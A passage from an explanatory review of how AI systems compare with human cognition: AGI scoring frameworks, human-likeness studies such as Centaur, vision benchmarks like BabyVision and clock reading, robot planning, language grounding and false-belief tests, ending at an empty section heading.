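GPT-5, for example, scored 7 points for reasoning. It got full marks for deduction (2), understanding what others believe (2) and planning (1), half marks for finding rules (2 out of 4), and none for adapting to feedback (0 out of 1). Ten of the 30 points it gained over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had no ability.

The table shows a jagged profile, with abilities far above the human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find easy. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers often hide the weaknesses with "capability contortions", such as using a huge context window in place of lasting memory, or web search to make up for unreliable recall. The system then appears more general than it is, and may fail when a task runs for weeks.

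The scores depend partly on judgment. People grade the answers by hand from descriptions and examples, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different graders to arrive at different totals. The scores also depend on the choice to weight all ten domains equally. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would drop from 57% to 51%. A score of 100% requires mastery of everything tested, so it doesn't describe a typical graduate. The framework has no scores for people, so nobody knows what a well-educated adult would get.

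In August 2026, the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score is for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, so it doesn't measure how far GPT-6.2 or its rivals are from 100%.

### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

When a score is a sum, a point gained in one domain cancels out a point lost in another. Suppose a system scores 100 on five abilities and 20 on the other five. Its arithmetic mean is (5 × 100 + 5 × 20) / 10 = 60, the same as that of a system scoring 60 on everything. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. The even system still gets 60, but the uneven one gets (100⁵ × 20⁵)^(1/10) = √2,000, or about 45.

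Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, holds that general intelligence requires sufficient competence in every essential domain, and that an average hides failures. In people, weak working memory limits reasoning, and in engineering the weakest component often limits the whole machine. Fourati's measure uses a family of means:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, and a lower p gives the weak ones more influence. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, letting it approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean, which is 33 for the uneven system above. Rather than pick one value, Fourati averages M(p) over the whole range from −1 to 1. The uneven system then gets about 45. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (Fourati's starting average for GPT-5 is 58%, one point higher than the figure Hendrycks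 and colleagues now give.)

The 24% depends heavily on GPT-5's only zero, its score for memory storage. A zero in any domain makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one in a million. With the domain scores in the table, a floor of 1% would raise the coherence score to about 36%, even though no tester could tell the two floors apart. Fourati also considers a storage score of 30%, which would raise the ordinary average from 57% to 60% but more than double the coherence score, to about 54%. The measure is therefore useful for detecting a missing ability but poor for judging how far a system still has to go.

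Fourati offers some outside support for the 24% figure from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar visual puzzles. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on it, much closer to 24% than to 58%. But this is weak evidence, because ARC-AGI-2 scores are the share of puzzles solved, while the 24% and 58% figures combine scores from ten domains.

Whether a system's strengths can compensate for its weaknesses depends on the job. A system that answers one-off calculus questions loses little by forgetting them afterwards, but one that has to run a project for months can't make up for missing memory with better calculus, so no single formula can fit both. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would still be severely limited, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

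### Measuring against actual people

Researchers often scrutinise the machine's score but take the human score for granted. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for the habit of comparing animals or machines with an inflated picture of human competence. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that this bias threatens the validity of comparisons between humans and neural networks. Researchers can address it by measuring human performance as a baseline.

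Google DeepMind's framework centers on comparing AI with a human baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists the framework's ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning and holding back an impulse. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

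Testers would first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty and be private, to keep them out of the system's training data. An independent body should audit the tasks and the results. A demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would then do the same tasks, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The system's result for each faculty is the percentage of people it outperforms. If it gets 70% of the planning tasks right and 620 out of 1,000 adults do worse, it is at the 62nd percentile, with a sampling error of about three points either way. If the tasks were easier, the same 70% score might put it near the bottom.

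Under the framework, a system that scored above the human median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample. Most people would not meet this standard themselves, because their abilities are uneven too. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median on all of them. Even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about 9% would be, assuming normally distributed scores. A machine could therefore miss the standard as most adults would, so it matters how far below the median its weakest faculty is.

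Burnell and colleagues published profiles only for three imaginary systems, because they don't think existing benchmarks can support profiles of real systems. Many benchmarks are public, and coverage of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition has large gaps. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these four abilities and of executive functions.

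### Giving the same answers as people

A system can reach the human level and still answer quite differently from a person. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how similar LLMs' answers are to people's, rather than whether they are correct. It used 258 psychology experiments on everyday reasoning and 50 LLMs released between April 2024 and April 2026. Many of the questions, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome, have no right answer.

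For each experiment, the researchers calculated R², the squared correlation between the models' average answers and people's. The best result was 0.59 for experiments in text, 0.58 for images and 0.43 for video. Comparing one half of the human participants with the other gave 0.93, 0.95 and 0.92. Larger and newer models came closer to people, but this improvement was much slower than their progress on maths and coding benchmarks.

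R² only measures whether a model's answers rise and fall with people's. If people rate the blame in three stories at 20, 40 and 60 and a model rates it at 40, 50 and 60, R² is still 1. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared the full spread of answers. They had to ask the models to estimate how a group of people would respond, because a model tends to give the same answer each time it is asked a question, while people disagree with each other.

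*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published by Binz, Akata and colleagues in *Nature* in July 2025, presents Centaur, the most ambitious attempt to reproduce human answers. The researchers transcribed 160 experiments into plain English, including about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. In one experiment, participants repeatedly pick one of two slot machines and see how many points they have won. The researchers then trained a small set of extra weights, added to Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B, to predict each participant's next choice.

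The researchers tested Centaur on the 10% of participants whose data they had kept out of training. Its average loss, the measure developers use in pretraining, was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised models psychologists had built for particular experiments. Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64% to the participant's actual choice, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

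Centaur also predicted people's choices well when an experiment's story changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and when a third slot machine was added to the usual two. When it played one of the slot-machine games by itself, it earned about as many points as people do (54.1 against 52.8). The evidence is weaker for logical reasoning, an entirely new field for the model. Centaur's loss there was 1.65, better than Llama's 1.92, but this means it typically gave a probability of only 19% to the answer a person chose. The questions came from the US law school admission test, which normally offers five options, so guessing evenly would give 20%.

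Liu and Ding suspected that Centaur was relying on statistical cues. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and deleted the instructions, leaving only the record of what each participant saw and did. In a second test, they replaced the instructions with a command to always output the letter J, which Centaur did not follow. In both tests, it still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding left only the sequence of keys pressed, it still predicted choices better on two of the four. They concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions.

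The test with only key presses is the most damaging because it suggests that much of Centaur's advantage can come from habits such as pressing the same key again. In a two-choice task where people repeat their last choice 80% of the time, a program that uses only this fact has a loss of 0.50. The other two tests are less damaging. A record of every choice and its result reveals a lot about the task, and a person could often work out the missing instructions from it. A real participant would have obeyed the order to answer J, but the researchers scored Centaur against people who had never received it.

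Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original instructions in every comparison, so it made some use of them. Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and did not examine Centaur's success with new people and altered experiments. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, judged in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* that the wider research programme survives but that the burden of proof has shifted to its supporters.

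Even perfect prediction of people's choices would not show how they think. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, sees Centaur as a step towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition", because it can predict a choice without containing the process that led a person to it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises the question of how far Centaur's results reflect the way the training data was put together. In the published paper, Binz and colleagues call such a model a step towards a unified theory of the mind, which is a more modest claim than the one in their 2024 draft. There is good evidence that Centaur can predict choices in familiar kinds of experiment, but much less that it works the way a mind does.

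### Whether human categories fit machines

Both frameworks sort machine abilities into categories that psychologists made for people, and these may not fit machines. Factor analysis finds which abilities go together by looking at how people differ from one another, and machines may differ in other ways. A test can also measure something different when a machine takes it. Repeating digits tests a person's memory because the person hears them only once. An LLM still has the digits in its context window, so its task is closer to reading them from a sheet of paper. GPT-4's full marks for working memory with text are therefore less impressive than they would be for a person.

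Burnell and colleagues concede much of this. They think some parts of human cognition probably don't matter for machines, and note that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as perceiving their surroundings by lidar (laser ranging). They respond by assessing what a system can accomplish and ignoring how it does so. For memory, they would test how much a system retains, for how long and how accurately, without separating short-term from long-term memory, because that division comes from how the brain works. Similarly, they ask only that an LLM understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it, even though the LLM receives the text as tokens rather than letters.

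Hendrycks and colleagues keep closer to the human design because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They test narrow abilities separately so that a workaround can't mask a weakness. The two approaches can give opposite results for the same system. An agent that writes notes to a file and looks them up a week later would count as remembering under DeepMind's framework, which evaluates the whole system with its built-in tools. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the file a contortion that masks weak memory. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge two drawbacks of DeepMind's approach. A model becomes more "intelligent" when someone improves its harness, and a history quiz tests only the ability to search if the system has web access.

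Ignoring the mechanism makes sense if the question is whether a machine can do a particular job, but it is less help in predicting what else the machine can do. Someone who can solve integrals can almost certainly count the people in a photograph, because human abilities tend to come together, but the same inference is unsafe for a machine. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still have to show how scores on their faculties relate to performance in the real world. GPT-5 scored 3 out of 10 for speed because it earned full marks for reading, writing and arithmetic and nothing on the other seven tests, which include reaction time and moving a mouse. The average of those ten tests would be a fair summary of a person's speed, but it misleadingly describes GPT-5 as neither fast nor slow.

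## Seeing, spatial judgement and physical action

A person who can name a mug can usually also see which way its handle points and pick it up without spilling the coffee. In machines these are three separate abilities. Machines are best at naming objects and much less reliable at judging exact shapes and positions. Moving a robot's hand to the handle needs its own training data.

Researchers test two main kinds of system on pictures. An image-recognition network labels a picture. A vision-language model is an LLM that also accepts pictures. Software cuts the picture into small squares, a network called an image encoder turns the squares into lists of numbers, and the LLM processes these lists along with the tokens of the question.

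### Naming objects

Vision-language models are excellent at naming things. Tousi, Shayanfar and Mur (2025) had people and neural networks quickly categorise partly hidden objects in photographs. The vision-language models did better than people when most of the object was hidden, while the accuracy of most networks trained only on images fell steeply. The vision-language models also made mistakes similar to people's. The time pressure may have hurt the people more than the models, but this is still a strong result on a task that once looked distinctively human.

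The same models can fail at tasks that look simpler. Scientists at the University of Auckland gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini clinical vision tests. The senior author, Katherine Storrs, said the models were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing unfamiliar shapes or the lengths of lines (Inside Government, *Auckland researchers find blindspots in AI vision*, 2026).

### Recognising an object by its outline

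A child can recognise a cat from its shadow, while a network can often label a photograph of a cat correctly from a patch of fur. Cat-shaped things in photographs nearly always have fur, so either clue is enough. To find out which one a network uses, researchers have to test it on images where the two don't appear together.

In 2018, researchers filled the silhouettes of 40 objects, each with the surface texture of a different object. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* reports that VGG-19, a standard network trained on ImageNet, ranked the shape's label first for only five of them. On average, that label ranked 209th of the network's 1,000 possible labels. Guessing would put it around 500th, so the network made some use of shape, but far too little to recognise most objects.

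In a much larger test, published in the journal *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs, using 240 images from 48 everyday categories. According to the dpa-AFX news report *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, some images were solid black silhouettes and others showed only a texture, such as fur without an outline. In another set, many small objects filled the picture, which kept the internal details but destroyed the usual outline. When the outline was the only clue, the networks consistently did worse than people, and none of them reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions.

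In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named them easily, but most of the networks failed, giving answers such as "crossword puzzle", "chain mail" and "nematode". All three are ImageNet labels, so many of the networks probably had to choose from a fixed list, like those that called stripes a crossword puzzle. That list also includes "tabby cat", so a network limited to it could still have labelled a cat correctly.

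Networks trained on pictures together with text were much closer to human accuracy overall, but they lost this advantage when the images disrupted the overall shape or tested it alone. In ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* (2026), He says the human ability to use overall shape is still unmatched. That fairly describes these networks, but frontier LLMs are a different kind of system and may not share this weakness to the same degree.

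*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (*PLOS ONE*, 2026) used computer-made objects with the shape of one thing and the texture of another. When only the outline revealed the shape, people identified it correctly in 87% of trials, and five top-performing networks averaged 35%. The comparison favoured the people because the researchers told only them whether to go by shape or by texture. But even if every answer based on texture counted as correct, the networks would reach only about 61%.

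### BabyVision

In early 2026, *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues) tested vision-language models on 388 picture puzzles that require very little language or general knowledge. The puzzles are based on children's textbooks and standard tests of visual development. Sixteen adults with university degrees did the whole set.

| Ability | Example | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
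| Telling fine details apart | Find the odd one out among 49 tigers | 92.3% | 46.2% | 27.3% |
| Following lines | Trace a tangled line to its end | 94.6% | 43.4% | 34.9% |
| Judging space | Count the blocks in a stack | 94.7% | 53.7% | 35.2% |
| Spotting patterns | Work out how a shape rotates | 97.8% | 53.9% | 54.9% |
| **All puzzles** | | **94.1%** | **49.7%** | **34.4%** |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest of the models. Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2%, and the best open-weight model got 22.2%. Scores varied widely between types of puzzle. Gemini got 83.3% on one kind of line puzzle, where several other models scored zero, but only 13.2% on another that involved connecting lines. It got 20.5% on counting stacked blocks, where the adults made no mistakes.

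Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with pictures. Such exams can overstate how well a model sees, because some questions can be answered from the text alone. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models could score 42.9% on MMMU without the pictures.

The researchers also gave 20 of the puzzles to 80 children from a single school population, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12. Based on the chart of results, The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* puts the average scores at about 40% for three-year-olds, 65% for six-year-olds and 88% for twelve-year-olds. Gemini got about 45% and GPT-5.2 about 20%. On these figures, three-year-olds got more than half the puzzles wrong, although Chen and colleagues say even three-year-olds can solve the tasks effortlessly. Each puzzle was worth five percentage points,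 so Gemini beat the three-year-olds by about one puzzle and trailed the six-year-olds by about four. The comparison with adults, which used all 388 puzzles, is much firmer.

These scores are for models from late 2025 or earlier. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer ones, so the 44-point gap between Gemini and the adults reflects the state of the art in January 2026 and may be smaller now.

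### What gets lost between the picture and the answer

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to a "verbalization bottleneck". In their account, a vision-language model turns a picture into a language-like form before reasoning about it, and loses whatever that form can't express, such as the exact curve of an edge. In one puzzle, tangled lines connect three pieces of rubbish to three coloured bins. A person would follow each line by eye, but Gemini described each route in words, switched to the wrong line at a crossing and swapped two of the answers.

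An image encoder outputs numbers, which could in principle record exact positions, but this information could be lost at either of two points. Developers often train encoders to match photographs with captions, and since captions rarely include exact angles, the encoder may learn to discard them. Or the encoder may keep the angles, but a model that reasons in writing may be unable to put them into words.

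Chen and colleagues trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 1,400 similar puzzles using reinforcement learning. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score for following lines fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. The researchers suggest that this training mainly improves written reasoning, which is little help in following a line. The results fit that explanation, but they come from one small model, and the fall in the line-following score is too small to mean much.

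Removing the need for words does not seem to be enough for models to solve these puzzles reliably. The researchers adapted 280 of the puzzles for image generators, which had to mark the answer on the picture. The best of them, Nano Banana Pro, scored 18.3%, and all three generators scored zero on mazes and on connecting lines. These scores aren't directly comparable with the others, because the models were different and a drawn path had to match the correct route exactly.

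### Reading a clock

To read an analogue clock, a model has to tell the two hands apart and judge their angles. At 6:50 the minute hand points to the 10 and the hour hand is most of the way from the 6 to the 7. Mixing up the hands gives a reading of about 10:34.

*Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) tested models on clocks and other measuring instruments and found that many tended to answer "10:10" whatever time the clock showed. Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct gave this answer for 73% of the real-world clock images, and GPT-5 for more than 20%. Few of the clocks showed 10:10, so Qwen can't have read many more than a quarter of them correctly. Advertisers usually set watches to ten past ten, which probably makes it the most common time in the training pictures. Image generators also tend to draw clocks showing 10:10, and *It's Always 10:10* (2026) classifies this as a separate category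 of error.

On ClockBench, a set of 180 clocks published in September 2025, people read 89% of the clocks correctly, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13% correctly. Newer models are probably much better. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (November 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to check what time generated clocks showed. The researchers are unlikely to have chosen models that usually misread clocks, but this is only indirect evidence of accuracy, and they also used a separate clock reader.

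### Planning for a robot and controlling it

A language model can plan for a robot without controlling its movements. Google's 2022 SayCan system had a fixed set of skills, such as "find a sponge" and "pick up the sponge". For each skill, a language model estimated how likely it was to be a useful next step, and another network estimated how likely the robot was to succeed at it from its current position. The system multiplied the two estimates and ran the skill with the highest result.

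Suppose someone asks the robot to clean up a spill, but no sponge is in sight. "Pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 for usefulness and 0.1 for the chance of success, which multiply to 0.06. "Find a sponge" might score 0.3 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

On 101 requests in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose the right steps 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. SayCan planned almost as well in the real kitchen, but the share of good plans it carried out fell from about 88% to 74%.

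Control also has to be much faster than planning, because a robot can't wait several seconds for an LLM when an object starts to slip from its grip. Some newer systems combine a slow network with a fast one. In Helix, which the robot maker Figure announced in February 2025, a vision-language model with 7 billion weights interprets the scene and the request seven to nine times a second. A second network, with 80 million weights, uses its output to send movement commands 200 times a second.

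Helix is a vision-language-action model, trained to output movements as well as to process pictures and words. An earlier example, Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023), represented movements as tokens. In tests with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which was not trained on web data. Web data helped RT-2 identify which object a person meant, but its physical skills were still limited to the kinds of movement in its robot data.

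### Robots in unfamiliar homes

A useful household robot has to work in homes it has never seen. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence introduced π0.5, a model trained on about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in about 100 homes, along with much more data from other robots and the web. The company tested it on jobs such as putting dishes in the sink in homes that were not in the training data. It did nearly as well as a version trained on data from the test homes, though it still made mistakes. In November 2025 the company reported that a later model, π*0.6, had learned from its own attempts and from human corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, this training more than doubled the number it completed per hour and roughly halved its failure rate.

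Both results come from the company that built the robots' software. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge was a shared test of 50 long household tasks in simulated homes. The winning team scored 26%, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks. People had recorded 10,000 demonstrations of these tasks by remotely controlling the same simulated robot. This shows that the robot's body was capable of the tasks and that the main shortcoming was in the software controlling it. The robot results here are all about a year old or older, and the field is changing quickly.

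### Lack of data or the wrong design

Moravec's paradox, that skills people find easy are hard for machines, no longer holds for naming the objects in a photograph. It still held for following lines and counting blocks in January 2026, and for housework at the end of 2025. The shortage of data that may limit robots could also affect vision, since online pictures are often labelled with the objects in them but rarely with where a line goes after it crosses another.

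Some evidence points to the networks' design instead. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, Baker and Elder (2022) altered animal silhouettes so that the local features remained but no longer fitted together properly. This made the animals harder for people to recognise but had little effect on the networks. Changing the networks' training and architecture did not make them respond like people.

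Later studies found more variation among networks. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested 86 models on pairs of images in which the same pieces were arranged to show two different objects. A model had to recognise both objects, so it couldn't rely on the pieces alone. The best results came from transformers trained on unlabelled images or on images with text. These models differ from older ones in both design and training, so the results don't show which mattered.

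Work on contour integration, the ability to join separate line segments into an outline, gives better evidence that more training data helps. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on fragmented pictures of everyday objects such as bananas and shovels. An earlier paper, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), compared pictures made of short line segments with pictures made of dots, which have no direction. Networks trained on more data benefited more from the segments' direction, and those that benefited more were also more accurate. Networks that the researchers trained specifically to join contours came to rely on shape more than networks trained to use shape. Doshi (2025) similarly found that standard convolutional networks trained to recognise objects could not join contours as people do,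 but could learn to with further training. So at least some existing designs can learn this skill, though ordinary training on photographs doesn't teach it to them.

Vlad Ayzenberg and colleagues compared children aged three to five with leading image-recognition models. The children did better than every model except those with more visual experience than a person could ever have. Enough data can therefore make up for whatever the networks lack, at least for recognising objects, but Ayzenberg concludes that human vision is far more data-efficient than current AI (Temple University, 2025).

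There is less reason to expect this for BabyVision's puzzles. The largest Qwen model that Chen and colleagues tested, with 235 billion weights, scored only nine points more than the version with 8 billion, and training the smaller one on 1,400 practice puzzles added less than five points. That is very little practice, though a model can't recover details that its encoder has discarded, however much it practises. The π0.5 results suggest that data from more homes helps robots a great deal in unfamiliar rooms, but they don't show how much data a robot would need to match a person's dexterity.

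Lack of data probably explains most of the gap in recognising shapes, and network design may explain why machines need so much more data than children do. To test this properly, researchers would have to train networks of different designs on the same amount and kind of experience a child gets, including handling objects and walking around them, which photographs leave out.

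## Language, meaning and understanding other people

Fluent text from an LLM does not prove that it also knows grammar, can connect words to things, or can reason about what other people believe. A person uses all four abilities when saying "The milk is off" to a friend who is making tea. The speaker produces a sentence that sounds natural in the situation, knows not to say "The milk are off", connects the words to a particular carton on the table, and infers from the friend reaching for the carton that she hasn't noticed.

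### Grammar and fluency

LLMs do very well on grammar. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews recent comparisons and finds that the models often match or beat people on linguistic tasks but process language differently.

Rating how natural a sentence sounds is one such task. The probability that a network gives a sentence is a poor guide by itself, because rare words and extra length both lower it. Researchers correct for this with a score called SLOR:

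SLOR = (log P − log U) / length

A network can give a jumbled sentence a higher probability than a proper one if the jumbled sentence uses more common words. Suppose log P, the log of the probability the network gives a sentence, is −18 for "The ocelot slept" and −17 for "Cat the slept". The correction subtracts log U, where U is the probability of the same words judged only by how common each one is, and divides the result by the number of words. If log U is −21 for the ocelot sentence and −15 for the jumbled one, their scores are 1 and −0.67, so the proper sentence scores higher. With this correction, the best network in a 2017 study reached a correlation of 0.53 with people's ratings. In 2026, Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for its ratings directly and got 0.89, though they used different sentences and a different kind of correlation.

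Jang and colleagues also found that people rate bad sentences higher and good ones lower after reading a passage of text. Looking at a picture first has almost no such effect on people, but it does affect the models' ratings. The researchers suggest that people filter the picture out, while a model processes it as part of the same context as the sentence.

Agreement between subject and verb shows how much test conditions matter. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", the verb "holds" goes with "man" and "are" goes with "keys". In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues found that several early transformers were almost perfect without the words "near the cabinet" and worse than chance with them. Lampinen (2024) pointed out that people in such experiments get instructions, but the models had received none. When he first showed two example sentences to Chinchilla, a DeepMind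 model, the small version did at least as well as people, and the large one beat them on nearly all the nested sentences. This is another case where a fairer test distinguished poor performance from a lack of competence. The models' advantage probably comes from memory, since attention can reach every earlier word in the context, while people lose track of them.

Storytelling is closer to everyday language, and people still did better than AI models at it. Ilinykh and colleagues (2026) compared 60 human stories about sequences of film images with stories by five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5. Their coherence score combines measures such as how well characters persist and how the topic changes. People scored 0.50 and the best models 0.45. With a more detailed prompt, the scores were closer, at 0.48 and 0.46.

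The human stories were also harder to predict. The open-weight model Qwen3-VL gave a typical word fragment a probability of about 7% in the human stories and 23–32% in those by other models. Lappin takes these results as evidence that LLM stories lack the coherence and creativity of human ones. The predictability gap is large, but unpredictable text isn't necessarily original, since typing errors are unpredictable too, and the human stories' lead of 0.02 in coherence is slight.

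Questions about what a sentence implies come closer to testing whether a model understands meaning. One such question is whether "Some men are playing a sport" follows from a sentence about men playing soccer. BERT, a Google model from 2018, scored suspiciously well on such questions even after researchers trained it on sentences corrupted until they made no sense. Lappin concludes from this and later studies that LLMs rely mainly on sophisticated pattern recognition, though most of the models behind that conclusion are now old.

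In *Shared Minds*, Tremblay, Marois and colleagues (2026) draw on 363 articles to argue that people also think by association, statistics and approximation, and that critics compare machines with an idealised human reasoner. The warning is fair, but "statistical processing" is so broad a description that two systems can both fit it and still differ as much as people and models do when a picture comes before a sentence.

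### Why text alone might not give meaning

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols get their meaning if they are defined only by other symbols. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that every entry led only to more characters. Harnad concluded that some symbols must get their meaning from the ability to identify things with the senses. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn "zebra" from the words "a horse with stripes". Harnad was criticising symbolic AI, and he thought neural networks might be able to connect symbols to the senses.

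Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied a similar argument to language models in 2020. It has three premises:

1. A model trained only on text has access only to linguistic form, meaning the words and characters themselves.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. Bender and Koller identify this as the speaker's communicative intent, which is usually about the world.
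3. No learner can work out this relation from form alone.

It follows that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

Their octopus thought experiment supports the third premise. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it learns to predict B's replies from patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well, and when A describes a homemade coconut catapult, it replies convincingly with praise. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

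### Replies to the octopus

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) reject the second premise. They argue that much of a word's meaning lies in its conceptual role, which is how the concept behind it relates to other concepts. "Unicorn" is meaningful although there are no unicorns. Understanding "aunt" largely consists of knowing how aunts are related to parents, sisters and nieces, and text contains plenty of evidence about those relations. Text even preserves some of the structure of perception. Abdou and colleagues (2021) found that models trained only on text represented colour words in a pattern that partly matched how similar the colours look to people.

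However, a word's conceptual role, meaning its relations to other words, explains the meaning of "aunt" well but that of "left" poorly. If someone swapped "left" and "right" throughout a library, the books would remain almost perfectly consistent. A reader with no body could learn from them that the two are opposites and that most people write with the right hand, but not which side is which.

The third premise looks weaker now than it did in 2020. When Bender and Koller gave A's plea for help to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, its replies were useless, but current LLMs give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller can fairly answer that this misses the point, because an LLM's training text is full of bears and sticks, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. That difference also limits what the thought experiment proves. An octopus that had read millions of books would fail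 far less often, and we can't predict from the argument where it would fail.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) accept that meaning needs a link to the world but argue that LLMs can have one. People write in response to the world, so patterns in text carry information about it. That isn't enough, because tree rings carry information about a tree's age without being statements about it. On their account, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and if learning or evolution preserved the state because it carries that information. Human feedback can meet the second condition, because when raters reward true answers, training strengthens the states that track the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière think pretraining alone may do the same in limited areas.

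This is the strongest of the replies, but it holds only to the extent that raters prefer true answers to ones that merely sound right. Running code against tests provides a firmer link, and Bender and Koller themselves accept that a learner given more than linguistic form could learn some meaning.

### What pictures and actions add

The premise that language models learn only from text no longer describes most frontier models, because their developers also train them on pictures. A vision-language model connects "mug" with photographs of mugs, and a robot model such as RT-2 connects "pick up the mug" with movements. For many everyday nouns, this meets Harnad's requirement that a system be able to pick out what the word names.

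A model given pictures may not use them. In a 2025 study that Lappin describes, Albaqshi and colleagues gave models diagnostic quizzes from neurology journals. Claude 3.5 beat two of the three human experts, but it scored 76.8% with or without the brain scans, so the written symptoms were apparently enough. Mollo and Millière hold that pictures and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They argue that a system could learn to match pictures with words and still treat both as patterns.

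In the workshop report *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view. They call the body crucial for grounding and hypothesise that general intelligence requires a body, partly because every undisputed example of intelligence has one. Those examples are also all made of living cells, so this argument is weak without an account of what the body contributes. Such an account is easy to give for spatial words, because a child learns which side is left by reaching and turning, but it is harder to give for words like "aunt" or "justice".

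The earlier results on vision suggest that grounding comes in degrees and varies from word to word. A model that names mugs reliably but reads most clocks as 10:10 connects "mug" to the world better than it connects "ten to seven".

### Stories about false beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Psychologists often test it with stories about false beliefs. In one, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn. The label says "chocolate", and she can't see inside. Children are asked what she thinks the bag contains. The right answer is chocolate, but most three-year-olds say popcorn, because they do not separate Sam's belief from what they know themselves. In another story, somebody moves an object while its owner is out of the room.

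LLMs' early results varied with the test and the scoring. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) cites Michal Kosinski's finding that a version of GPT-3.5 scored 93%, about the level of a nine-year-old. In his 2024 paper, GPT-4 solved only 75% of 40 newly written tasks, about the level of a six-year-old. The scoring in that paper was much stricter, because a model had to get eight related stories right to pass a task, including some in which the character's belief was true. If its mistakes were independent, a model that got 96.5% of the stories right would pass only 75% of the tasks.

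Small changes to the stories showed that the models' success was shallow. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Tomer Ullman altered the stories in 2023 so that the false belief disappeared. In one, he made Sam's bag transparent so that she could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate. The model had apparently learned how such stories usually end. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the standard stories and their answers are all over the internet, so passing one of these tests proves little.

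Newer models can almost always identify where a character wrongly believes an object to be. In an experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 assigned essentially all its probability to that location, while GPT-4o-mini assigned it only 12–35%. Researchers have therefore moved on to tests in which a model must act on what others believe.

### Acting on what others believe

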